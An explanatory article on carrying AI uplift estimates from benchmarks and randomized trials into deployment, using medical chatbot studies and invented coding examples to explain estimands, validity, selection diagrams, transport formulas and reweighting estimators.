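# Transporting AI capability and uplift estimates from benchmarks to deployment

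## What it means to carry a study result into the real world

Most of what we know about an AI system's abilities comes from tests. A developer runs the system through a fixed set of questions, or a university pays volunteers to work with it for an hour. People then use the results to make decisions about other people in other settings, such as the public after the product's release or someone trying to misuse it. Epidemiologists and social scientists have long faced the same problem, for example when they use a drug trial in one city to predict what the drug will do in another. They have developed a vocabulary and some exact rules for dealing with it.

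A language model can do much better on medical questions by itself than people do with its help. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them to three language models. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-4o, named at least one relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Some could consult one of the models, and the rest used whatever they would use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people without a model. The groups did not differ detectably in deciding what to do next, such as staying at home, seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Part of the gap between the models' results and their users'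 arose because users left out symptoms, and part because they often failed to pick up relevant conditions the model mentioned, which GPT-4o did in 65.7% of its conversations.

In a field study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a later release of GPT-4o inside the medical-records software of 16 Kenyan clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without it. Expert reviewers read the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the AI. There was no clear difference in patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the estimate favoured the AI (an odds ratio of 0.77), but the 95% interval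 of 0.55 to 1.08 included no effect.

The same family of model was nearly perfect, worse than a web search, and good for paperwork with no proven benefit to the patient. These results don't contradict each other because they measure different things. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users more or only widen the gap between how the model performs alone and how it performs when people use it.

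### Benchmarks, trials and estimands

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the AI system usually works through the tasks alone. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get access to the AI. This makes the groups with and without access alike on average in every other way, so a difference in their results larger than chance would produce must come from the access.

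Uplift is the effect of access to an AI system on human performance, compared with a stated alternative without that access. It can be zero or negative, as it was for the volunteers who had to name a condition. Organisations use the word loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI safety institute uses it only for help given to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

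Stating the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, resolves this sort of confusion. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study should define this quantity in terms that exist outside any statistical model. For uplift, the definition has to specify whose outcome is measured, on which tasks, with which AI, and against which alternative. One estimand in the British study is the average difference in how often UK adults in autumn 2024 would name a relevant condition for these ten scenarios using GPT-4o in a chat window, compared with using the help they would normally use at home. The 94.7% belongs to a different estimand, which includes no user and no alternative, so it is not an uplift.

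### One person, one task

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes, an idea that *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces to Jerzy Neyman's work on experiments in the 1920s and Donald Rubin's extension of it in 1974. Suppose an invented person, Maya, is given the scenario about a sudden severe headache. Y(1) is her result if she has the chatbot, and Y(0) is her result if she does not. Each result is 1 if she names a relevant condition and 0 if she doesn't. The chatbot's effect on Maya for this task is Y(1) − Y(0), which equals 1 if she would succeed only with the chatbot, −1 if she would succeed only without it, and 0 if it makes no difference.

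Nobody can observe Maya's outcome both with the chatbot, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). Letting her try again without the chatbot doesn't solve this, because she has already seen the case. Researchers can instead estimate the average effect over a group, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average. This equals the difference of the averages, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], and each arm of a trial supplies one of those averages.

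An average effect can hide large differences between people. In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine heart transplants for the twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero, but the operation kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died. An average can also be positive when most people lose, which Peng Ding sets as an exercise in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). For example, if a hypothetical AI tool saves four people 30 minutes each and slows six people by 10 minutes each, the average saving is 6 minutes. In a workplace where more than three quarters of people are like those six, the tool would lose time on average.

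The prediction for a new group also depends on the scale used to state the effect. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) notes that an effect can be stated as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises success on a hard task from 2% to 4%. In a target group that already succeeds 40% of the time, adding two percentage points predicts 42% success with AI, while doubling the rate predicts 80%. The trial alone gives no reason to prefer either prediction.

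### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is how accurately a study identifies cause and effect for the people and conditions it included. Construct validity is how well the things a study manipulates and measures match the concepts they are meant to represent, for instance whether a good mark for clinical notes means good care. External validity is how well an effect holds for other people, settings and outcomes.

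Randomization secures only the first of these three. *External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) expresses the difference between the two arms of a study as the true effect in the population of interest plus four errors. The first two are internal and arise when the groups differed from the start, or when the treated group responds to treatment differently from how the untreated group would. Randomization removes both, on average. The third arises when the sample responds differently from the people left out of it, and the fourth when the treatment or outcome in the study differs from the one that matters.

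To illustrate the third error, suppose one fifth of a country's clinicians would join a trial, and AI cuts their error rate by 10 percentage points but everyone else's by only 2. The true national effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points, but a flawless trial of the volunteers would estimate it at 10. The estimate is off by the share of clinicians left out times the gap in effects, 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4 points. Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 3.6. Findley and colleagues conclude that a randomized experiment on an unrepresentative sample has no automatic advantage over an observational study of a representative one. They don't claim the reverse either. Which study is better depends on which errors are larger, and often nobody knows.

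### Generalizing and transporting

Generalizing a study result means applying it to the population the sample came from, while transporting it means applying it to a different population. Bean and colleagues balanced their groups to resemble the UK adult population, so a claim about UK adults doing these scenarios is a generalization, though an imperfect one because all participants came from an online recruitment platform. A claim about patients in Nairobi would be a transport. The source is the setting that produced the result, and the target is the setting the claim is about. An effect is transportable if we can compute it in the target from the source results and what we know about the target.

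The Kenyan trial took place in one private network of urban clinics, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against assuming the same result in rural or public ones. They suspect that the benefit might be larger there, because the network they studied already audited its clinicians closely and so had less room to improve. That is plausible, but a clinic without the tests or drugs that the model recommends could just as easily gain less, and the trial has no data to show which would happen.

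Going from a benchmark to deployment nearly always involves transporting the result, which is difficult because the target is hard to describe. A user's next input depends on the previous answer, the interface and the task. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that specifying a probability distribution over possible inputs does not ensure that future conversations will follow it. The claim that a test represents a particular population of uses therefore needs a supporting argument.

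### How source and target come to differ

Findley and colleagues group the possible differences by units, treatments, outcomes, settings, time and mechanisms. A slightly different grouping is more convenient for AI.

The most obvious difference between a study and the real world is the people. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials. One had wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much. One assumption in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) is that most studies in laboratory biology will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI.

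Tasks also change between test and use. An exam question lays out the relevant facts and four possible answers, while a worried patient writes a few lines with no answers to choose from. The exam format can produce lower scores. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models scored 63.6% on judging how urgently a patient needed care when the questions had an exam format, and 70.1% when they came as ordinary patient messages.

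The same model name can also refer to different versions of an AI, used in different ways. In the British study, volunteers used GPT-4o through a chat window and had to think of what to ask. In the Kenyan study, a later release of GPT-4o read the clinician's notes and offered recommendations unprompted. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw a model begin to refuse requests after an update that left its name unchanged. Hernán and Robins raise the same concern about surgeons, because "the effect of a heart transplant" has no definite value if the patient would live under one surgeon and die under another.

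The alternative without AI is easy to forget because it never appears in the headline. Another interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The same Copilot will probably look better when compared with a bare text editor than with autocomplete.

Two studies may measure different outcomes even when everything else is the same. Before the randomized trial, the same Kenyan network tried an almost identical tool in a study of 39,849 visits. OpenAI, which took part, announced a 16% fall in diagnostic errors, and Devex reported a 13% fall in treatment errors. The later trial's main measure was whether patients recovered, which is a different outcome from recorded errors, and it could not confirm a benefit.

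Finally, a study's result depends on when the study takes place. If a researcher reruns it six months later, the same participants will be more used to chatbots, and that alone will change the result.

These differences can also interact. Findley and colleagues give the example of a survey result that would hold in another year or with another outcome measure, but not if both changed at once. Checking the differences one at a time can therefore miss such interactions.

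### Uplift now and uplift later

A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies do not separate two questions about time. The first, in the researcher's words, is "how good are people at using AIs for this task right now?" The second is how well people would perform if a developer released the model and they then spent a few years getting much better at using it. Trials mostly answer the first question, but people who make safety decisions often want an answer to the second.

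Uplift in a trial today and uplift in later use are different estimands, because users' skill and the alternatives to the AI system both change over time. One interviewee expected a complete novice to show little uplift today but perhaps to succeed after six months of learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of novices complete a task without AI and 12% with it, an uplift of 2 points. Three years later, practised users complete it 30% of the time, but search engines and older free models have also improved, and people without the new system now succeed 20% of the time. The later uplift is 10 points, which is five times the trial's figure but half the 20 points one would get by comparing the future users with the old control group.

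Uplift can change after a wide release because users gain practice and because more of the people around them have the system. The usual definition of a causal effect assumes that one person's result does not depend on whether others have the treatment. Hernán and Robins call violations of this assumption interference. In a trial with fifty AI users, few other people have the system. After release, colleagues share techniques, which may raise everyone's uplift, and competitors also have the tool, which may cancel any advantage it gave. Researchers can partly account for practice by training participants first or recruiting heavy users, but nobody has years of experience with a newly released model.

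## The conditions under which an effect can be carried over

Source and target always differ in some way, so a difference alone is no reason to discard a study. Many differences are harmless, and simple arithmetic can correct for others, but a few make the study useless for the target. Lists of possible differences, like the one in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, don't help much in telling these kinds apart or in deciding when a result carries over.

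In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) aim to provide what they call licences to transport, which are assumptions that, if true, would justify using a result elsewhere. They say researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because naming a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism.

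### Selection diagrams

The method starts with a causal graph, a drawing in which each variable is a point and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. In a hypothetical trial of an AI coding tool, researchers recruit people who maintain free software, give them tasks from their own projects, and toss a coin for each task to decide whether they may use AI. A company wants to know how the tool would affect its staff, who often work on code that somebody else wrote.

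The graph has five variables: the tool (AI or none), the developer's experience, the developer's familiarity with the code, the length of the task (its size before anyone starts work), and the time taken. The first four all have arrows into the time taken. Experience also has an arrow into familiarity, because more experienced developers have usually seen more of the code.

Next, for each variable, if the process that determines it might differ between the trial and the company, the analyst adds a point labelled S with an arrow into that variable. The result is a selection diagram. Here S points at familiarity, because the researchers chose people who knew the code, and at task length, because they chose tasks that fit into an afternoon. We assume the mix of experience is the same in both places, so S doesn't point at experience.

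The analyst makes a strong assumption by leaving out an S arrow, since adding one only allows that something may differ. If there is no arrow from S to the time taken, the analyst is assuming that developers with the same experience, familiarity, task length and tool would take the same time on average in both places.

The analyst then tests whether the effect can be carried over by deleting any arrows into the tool, since the experimenter sets it, and looking for a set of variables Z that blocks every path from S to the time taken. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. Holding a variable fixed normally blocks the paths that run through it, so comparing only tasks of equal length blocks the path S → task length → time taken. But if two arrows on a path both point into a variable, the path is already blocked there, and holding that variable fixed opens it.

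Because of that exception, Z has to include experience as well as familiarity and task length, even though S points only at the last two and the two groups are equally experienced overall. This is easy to miss without drawing the graph, which shows that S and experience both point at familiarity, so holding familiarity fixed opens the path S → familiarity ← experience → time taken. The trial's developers know the code because the researchers picked them for it, while the company's staff who know the code tend to be its more experienced ones. If we compare only people who know the code, the company's will therefore be more experienced than the trial's.

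S could also point at the tool, if the company's developers would choose AI more often than the trial's developers when free to choose. This is harmless, because the trial assigned the tool by coin toss, whatever the developers preferred. An update that changes the model behind the same product name is much more serious. It can change how long work with "the tool" takes, so S then points directly at the time taken, and no information about developers or tasks can block that arrow.

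The setting where a tool is used can matter in the same way. The benefit of AI-assisted diagnosis may depend on specialist oversight, access to further investigations, or clinicians who correct the system's errors, according to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. An analyst who applies the result to a hospital that lacks these has to include them in the diagram.

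### The transport formula

Suppose that Z contains only features that the treatment cannot change, and that Z blocks S from the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the effect in the target is then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P stands for probabilities in the source and P* for probabilities in the target. Here, the outcome y is the time taken, and the treatment x is AI or no AI. The notation do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x for everyone, which is different from looking at people who chose x themselves. Each z is one combination of the features in Z, such as an experienced developer with a short task in unfamiliar code.

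P(y | do(x), z) is the distribution of times the trial found for cases of kind z under treatment x. P*(z) is the share of such cases in the target, which the company can find in its own records without an experiment. Σ_z sums over all the kinds. To get the uplift, we apply the formula once with AI and once without, and compare the two results.

This adjustment can reverse a finding. In an invented example, every task takes 100 minutes without AI, and AI's effect depends only on whether the code is familiar. With AI, tasks take 120 minutes on familiar code and 70 minutes on unfamiliar code. In a study where 80% of the tasks involve familiar code, the average with AI is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 70 = 110 minutes, 10% more than without AI. In a company where 30% of the tasks do, the average is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 70 = 85 minutes, 15% less than without AI. AI leaves the average unchanged when 60% of the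 tasks involve familiar code.

The study in this example was sound, but the company could not have worked out its own result from the headline figure alone. If AI had added 10% to every task, familiar or not, the study would still have found a 10% loss, and the company would have had the same loss. To tell these cases apart, the company needs the study's results broken down by familiarity.

Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, tried this kind of correction on a computer simulation of AI help with code review. They simulated 1,000 reviewers, with AI helping the less experienced more. More experienced reviewers were less likely to join the trial, and about 175 joined in all. The true average effect across the 1,000 was 16.7 on an arbitrary scale. Over 50 runs, the plain difference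 between the trial's two groups greatly overestimated this effect. Two methods based on the transport conditions came close, though the estimates from one varied much more from run to run. They designed the simulation so that experience was the only effect modifier and the analyst could measure it perfectly. The results therefore show that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are harder to check with real reviewers.

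Choosing Z is harder when the analyst has only a proxy for the feature that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York. The effect varies with age, but the data from both cities include only a proxy for age, language proficiency, which doesn't affect the outcome itself. Proficiency could differ between the cities for either of two reasons, and the data can look identical in both cases. If New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If they are the same age but learn languages earlier, the result carries over unchanged, and adjusting for proficiency would introduce an error.

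This could easily happen in the coding example. A company might measure familiarity by how many changes a developer has saved to a project. If its developers have saved fewer changes than the developers in the trial did, they may know the code less well, or they may save their work in bigger pieces. Someone has to find out how they work before deciding whether to adjust.

### When the treatment changes Z

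Some features that shape the effect come into being only after the treatment starts. A developer who gets code from an AI can accept it as it stands or rework it, and companies differ in how much reworking they expect. The share of reworked tasks in the company's past records is no help, because there was no AI output to rework. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for this case replaces P*(z) with a different term:

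P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

The new term, P*(z | do(x)), is how common each value of z would be in the target if everyone there received treatment x. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes 60 minutes without AI, 40 with AI if the developer accepts its code, and 70 if the developer reworks it. Half of the developers in a trial rework it, so the average with AI is 55 minutes and AI saves 5 minutes. In a company with strict standards, 80% would rework it, so the average with AI would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 minutes, which is 4 minutes longer than without AI.

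To find that 80%, the company could look at staff who already use AI. This works if nothing affects both who uses AI and how much they rework its output. If careful people avoid AI and also rework more, for example, the figure from current users would be too low. The company could instead give AI to a random group and record only how often they rework its code. That is still an experiment in the target, but smaller than a full trial of the tool.

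The formula also needs Z to block S from the outcome, which is easy to get wrong when Z comes after the treatment. Hard tasks may both take longer and lead people to rework more. The trial's 70 minutes would then partly reflect how hard those tasks were, and a company that reworks easy tasks too would lose less time than the formula predicts. The analyst would have to include difficulty in Z to fix this. Surrogate outcomes raise the same problem, since a test score taken after the treatment comes between the treatment and the result that matters.

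### What the completeness theorem says

More complicated diagrams need more complicated formulas, which the analyst can derive with Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. One rule lets the analyst drop an observation that is irrelevant once the treatment is set. The analyst tries to rewrite the target effect until no term contains both do and S. The terms that contain do then come from the source experiment, and those that contain S come from observational data on the target.

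Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that these rules are complete. If the assumptions in a diagram are enough to compute the effect in the target, the three rules and ordinary probability will produce a formula, and an algorithm can find it. If the algorithm fails, no other method could succeed with the same diagram and kinds of data. The theorem assumes the diagram is correct, so an analyst who draws it wrongly will get a wrong formula. It also does not guarantee that the study is large enough to estimate each term well.

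In the smallest graph for which no formula exists, the treatment affects the outcome, a hidden factor affects both the treatment people choose and the outcome, and S points at the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that no formula exists by building two models that match in all the available data but have different effects in the target.

Their models are abstract, but an invented example about code can illustrate them. Half of all tasks suit AI. Developers can tell which ones, though researchers can't, and developers who choose for themselves always use AI on those tasks and never on the others. In the source, a bug appears whenever AI is used on a task that doesn't suit it or isn't used on one that does, and never otherwise. Developers who choose for themselves therefore have no bugs, while in a trial that assigns AI at random, half of the tasks done with AI have bugs, and so do half of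 those done without it. In the target, developers who choose for themselves have a bug in every task.

Perhaps every task in the target has a bug whatever the tool, or perhaps the pattern there is reversed and bugs appear exactly when the tool suits the task. Both possibilities fit everything the researchers can observe. But if the target's managers made everyone use AI, bugs would appear in all tasks in the first case and in only half in the second. Collecting more data from the source or observing the target for longer would not show which is true.

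An experiment in the target setting would settle which story is true, and an extra assumption might too. The reversed story sounds absurd, and assuming that a suitable tool never makes bugs more likely rules it out. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that such assumptions can justify carrying over an effect when the diagram alone doesn't.

Removing the hidden factor would also solve the problem, because researchers could then compare users and non-users of AI in the target and wouldn't need the trial. But a model that nobody has used yet has no users to compare, so an arrow from S to the outcome is especially damaging to predictions made before a release, even when nothing is hidden.

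### Exchangeability and overlap

Statisticians who work with potential outcomes, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without it, state the conditions without a graph. The main condition is exchangeability between source and target: among cases with the same Z, the average of Y(1) is the same in both settings, and so is the average of Y(0). In symbols,

E[Y(a) | Z = z, source] = E[Y(a) | Z = z, target], for a = 0 and a = 1.

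The first condition holds if Z passes the test in the selection diagram. The other condition is overlap, which requires that every value z in the target has some chance of appearing in the source. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (2019) states both conditions and, for simplicity, also assumes that everyone keeps to the assigned treatment and nobody drops out. Neither assumption is safe when a developer in the group without AI can easily open a chatbot.

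Without overlap, part of the target effect is unknown. Suppose the invented coding study had used only familiar code. It would have found the 20% loss there and nothing about unfamiliar code, which makes up 70% of the company's work. With AI, the familiar tasks contribute 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes to the company's average task time, which is 100 minutes without AI. The other tasks could in principle take any amount of time with AI, so the study could establish only that AI would save no more than 64%.

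Researchers can look for gaps in overlap, but exchangeability is harder to check. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) calls it "often a strong and untestable assumption", to be judged on knowledge of the subject. Adding features to Z makes exchangeability more believable but overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no features already define 1,024 kinds of case, and a trial with 50 developers will miss most of them.

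A trial's entry rules can also limit the target population. According to *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018), if exchangeability holds only after adjusting for all the features that determine eligibility, the target can include only people who would have been eligible for the trial. For example, a trial that excluded beginners could not support a claim about beginners if being a beginner changes the effect.

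### Ratios and differences

Exchangeability as stated above covers the outcomes both with and without AI, so it determines the effect on any scale. Researchers sometimes make a weaker assumption, that only the effect is the same in both settings for each kind of case. They then have to choose a scale, and the right one depends on how the target differs from the source.

The familiar tasks took 100 minutes without AI and 120 with it. If the company's computers are so slow that everything takes twice as long, the tasks take 200 and 240 minutes. AI still adds 20% to the time, but the difference grows from 20 minutes to 40. If slow computers instead add a flat 100 minutes to every task, the times are 200 and 220 minutes. AI still adds 20 minutes, but that is now an increase of only 10%.

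The time tasks take without AI also matters when we average over different kinds of task. In the earlier example, both kinds took 100 minutes. Suppose instead that unfamiliar tasks take 200, while AI still increases the time on familiar code by 20% and reduces it on unfamiliar code by 30%. With the same 30/70 mix, the company's average falls from 170 minutes to 134, a saving of 21% instead of 15%. The study with the 80/20 mix would find a slowdown of only about 3%, because its few unfamiliar tasks account for more of the total time. Even if we trust the percentages for each kind of task, we therefore need to know how long the target's tasks take without AI to estimate the average effect.

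### The objection from missing knowledge

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, doubt that researchers usually know enough to use these methods. Randomized trials are appealing largely because they don't require a theory of what else affects the outcome, but researchers need such a theory to use the result elsewhere. They have to know which features change the effect, measure them in both settings, and have reason to think the same causes operate in both.

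Even well-studied effects vary a great deal. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates, from a range of countries, of how school attendance changes when governments pay poor families on conditions such as sending their children to school. The reasons this should work are fairly clear, and all but four of the estimates are positive, but they range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. In other cases the target may lack whatever made the treatment work. A car's accelerator is a lever, like the one on a toaster, but pressing it doesn't brown bread.

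Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that the new assumptions are easier to defend than the ones that randomization removes. Researchers may not know why patients choose a drug, but they know a good deal about how they recruited people for their own trial. Pearl also appeals to completeness. If the theory shows that an assumption is necessary, researchers can avoid it only by assuming something else, even if they consider it too strong.

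This is correct, but showing that an assumption is necessary doesn't show that it's true. Researchers decide who enters a trial of a coding tool, but not what a company's staff will use it for next year. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph does, and that analysts may have only part of it. Frattini and colleagues knew of no earlier use of these methods in software engineering, though that may only be because few people in the field had heard of them.

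However, the objection is not a reason to prefer a simpler alternative. A manager who reads that AI slowed developers by 10% and expects the same at the company also assumes something about how the two places differ. Drawn as a diagram, the assumption is that no unblocked path leads from S to the outcome. This is a very strong claim, and the manager has probably never considered it. Deaton and Cartwright agree that people who carry results over should be explicit about causal structure. They disagree with Pearl mostly about how often anyone can do this well.

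For AI, the diagram will probably be most useful for showing what to measure and when to stop trying to carry an effect over. Drawing it for the coding trial showed that the researchers should record experience as well as familiarity. If the company plans to use a much newer model, the diagram will also have an arrow from S to the time taken. In that case the trial can't be used to estimate the effect at the company, and the company should run a small trial of its own.

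### What the treatment and the outcome really were

A correct diagram and a sound formula can still lead to a false claim if researchers mislabel what they tested. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* that construct validity is as necessary to a general causal claim as randomization is. A claim of the form "this causes that under these conditions" has to be right about the cause, the effect and the conditions, as well as the causal link.

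They illustrate this with a fictional experiment on people summoned for jury service. Half get a postcard with an ordinary reminder, and half get one that threatens fines or prison. Turnout rises by 10% with the threat, and the researchers conclude that threats work. But the threatening card also had a longer text, so they can't tell whether the threat or the length raised turnout. When the researchers repeat the experiment in a richer county, they find no effect and attribute this to wealth without testing that explanation.

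"Access to AI" is also a bundle of this kind. In a trial it may include a particular model, an hour of training, a researcher on hand to answer questions, and novelty. If the training produced most of the benefit, the transport formula would still correctly predict the effect of the whole bundle in the company. But if the company bought the model and skipped the training, it would get much less benefit than predicted. Every number in the calculation could be right, but the label "access to AI" would hide the fact that the estimate included training.

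Esterling and colleagues apply the same reasoning to conditions. They argue that claims about transport must concern the actual conditions that change an effect, which researchers usually can't observe directly, and not just the variables they recorded. As with language proficiency, the same recorded value can reflect different conditions in different settings. "Ten years of experience" may mean ten years of varied work at one company and ten years of the same tasks at another, so two developers with the same recorded experience may respond differently to AI.

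The outcome needs the same scrutiny, because sometimes nobody can be certain whether a result was correct. The blog post *Validate Me* describes this as lacking an answer sheet. When a Danish doctor decides whether to prescribe antibiotics for a suspected urinary infection, a laboratory culture later shows whether the patient had one. A system that screens private messages for criminal intent may never get such an answer. Coding falls in between. A test suite can show that a program passes its tests, but the quality of the code may become clear only years later, when somebody has to change it.

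## Reweighting a study to match the real world

A company that accepts the assumptions behind the transport formula still has to calculate an estimate from the trial data. The coding example needed only simple arithmetic because it had one feature with two values. With several features, most combinations of values appear in the trial once or never, so the analyst needs a statistical model to fill the gaps. The tutorial *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* compares three standard ways to do this.

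### Three estimators

Suppose the invented coding study had 100 tasks, 80 on familiar code and 20 on unfamiliar code, with half of each kind done with AI. The company draws 100 past tasks from its records, and 30 of them involved familiar code. As before, every task takes 100 minutes without AI. With AI, familiar tasks take 120 minutes and unfamiliar ones take 70.

In outcome modelling, the analyst uses the study's results to fit two models that predict a task's time from its features, one for tasks done with AI and one for tasks done without it. The analyst then applies both models to every task in the company's records and averages each model's predictions. The average with AI is 85 minutes, the same as the transport formula gave.

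Inverse-odds weighting changes how much each study task counts. The analyst puts the study's tasks and the company's in one table and estimates, from a task's features, the probability p that it came from the study. Each study task gets the weight (1 − p)/p. For familiar code, 80 of the 110 tasks in the table came from the study, so the weight is 30/80 = 0.375. For unfamiliar code it is 70/20 = 3.5. The weighted average for the 50 tasks done with AI is then

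(40 × 0.375 × 120 + 10 × 3.5 × 70) / (40 × 0.375 + 10 × 3.5) = 85 minutes.

If the trial had assigned AI more often to one kind of task, the analyst would also divide each task's weight by the probability of the assignment it received. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as here, is safer than dividing by the number of target cases, because the latter can produce impossible results such as a success rate above 100%.

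Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with an outcome model. The analyst averages the model's predictions over the company's tasks, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors (actual minus predicted time) on the study's tasks. Suppose the analyst leaves familiarity out of the model, which then predicts that every task takes 110 minutes with AI, the study's average. These predictions are 10 minutes too low for familiar tasks and 40 minutes too high for unfamiliar ones. With the correct weights, the average error is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 40 = −25, so the estimate is 110 − 25 = 85 minutes, which is correct. If the weights are wrong but the model is right, the errors average zero and the estimate is still 85. If both the weights and the model ignore familiarity, the estimate is 110, which is 25 minutes too high.

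So only one of the two models needs to be correct, meaning that it correctly describes how the recorded features relate to time taken or to being in the study. But if the data lack an important feature, the answer can be wrong even when both models are correct.

None of the methods needs outcomes from the target, so a company can use them before it buys the tool. Outcome modelling and doubly robust estimation need the features of individual target cases, or at least a count of the cases with each combination of features. Weighting sometimes needs only the total for each feature. *Elements of External Validity* describes a reanalysis of a door-to-door canvassing experiment in Miami, with weights chosen to match the totals for Florida adults on the six features measured in both the experiment and the Florida survey, including age, religiosity and party. The estimated effects hardly changed,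 but their standard errors grew.

The methods also gave similar answers in a trial of heart surgery that the tutorial reanalyses. Of the eligible patients, 780 agreed to randomization and 1,319 declined. Surgery cut the estimated ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points among participants. For those who declined, the estimated reduction was 1.3 to 1.9 points across six versions of the methods. All the intervals were wide and included zero, so it isn't clear from the data whether the effect of surgery really differed between the two groups.

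### Effective sample size

After weighting, the study has the company's mix of tasks but contains less information. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / (80 × 0.375² + 20 × 3.5²) = 10,000 / 256.25 ≈ 39.

If times vary equally within both kinds of task, the standard error is about 1.6 times what 100 tasks with the company's mix would give. To match that precision, the researchers would need about 256 tasks with the study's mix.

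The loss comes from relying on very few tasks. Ten unfamiliar tasks carry 70% of the weight in the AI arm. If one of them had taken 100 minutes longer because the developer's computer crashed, the company's predicted average would rise by 7 minutes, cutting the predicted saving by nearly half. The same delay on a familiar task would raise the average by 0.75 minutes.

Outcome models are less affected because they can use every task to estimate the pattern. In one of the tutorial's simulations, with 200 trial participants in a group of 2,000, the variance of the normalized weighting estimate was about 15 times that of the outcome model. The best doubly robust version had about twice the outcome model's variance. But all the models in this simulation were correct. When the outcome model is wrong and the weights vary a lot, a doubly robust estimate can be worse than the outcome model alone.

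### Kinds of task the study never included

Suppose a fifth of the company's tasks are database migrations, and the study included none. The weight for a migration would be its share of the company's tasks divided by its share of the study's tasks, or 20% divided by zero, which is undefined. An analyst who hasn't recorded task type may never notice the problem. The software will spread the weight over the study's other tasks, and the result will look like an estimate for the whole company.

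An outcome model can estimate savings on the missing tasks only by extrapolating from other tasks. If AI saved 10% on one-hour tasks and 20% on two-hour tasks, a straight line through those points predicts that it saves 100% on ten-hour tasks. Doubly robust estimation does not help, because it needs observed outcomes on the missing tasks to correct the model's errors there, and the study has none. The defensible choices are to collect data on the missing type or to limit the claim to the other 80% of the work. Capping extreme weights makes the estimate steadier but changes which population it describes.

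A new AI model creates the same kind of gap for every task, because nobody in the study used it for any task. Trials rarely include more than one version, and those that do may not allow a comparison. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor in Sierra Leone, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and, after an update, Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. They sat only one final test, so its results can't show how much each version contributed.

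New ways of working have this effect too. If the study's developers asked a chatbot for one function at a time, the study contains no cases of a developer supervising five AI agents working in parallel. People may also give those agents some work they would never have started before, which the company's old records won't contain either. In that case, even a study reweighted to match last year's task mix perfectly would not represent the work people do now.

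### The data from the target

For a coding tool, the company would need to know at least its mix of tasks, its developers' experience, how they use AI and what standard their work has to meet. Companies keep different records, but the first two are probably the easiest to find. Software teams usually keep a list of tasks with titles and dates, though seldom an estimate of size made before the work began. Personnel records show years of service, but developers' familiarity with a piece of code is harder to establish.

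A company may know who has a licence for an AI tool, and perhaps how many requests each person sends. It is much less likely to know whether people check the answers or also use a private chatbot. Quality standards may be the worst recorded. Test results and reviewers' comments are kept, but reviewers mostly don't write down how good code has to be before they accept it.

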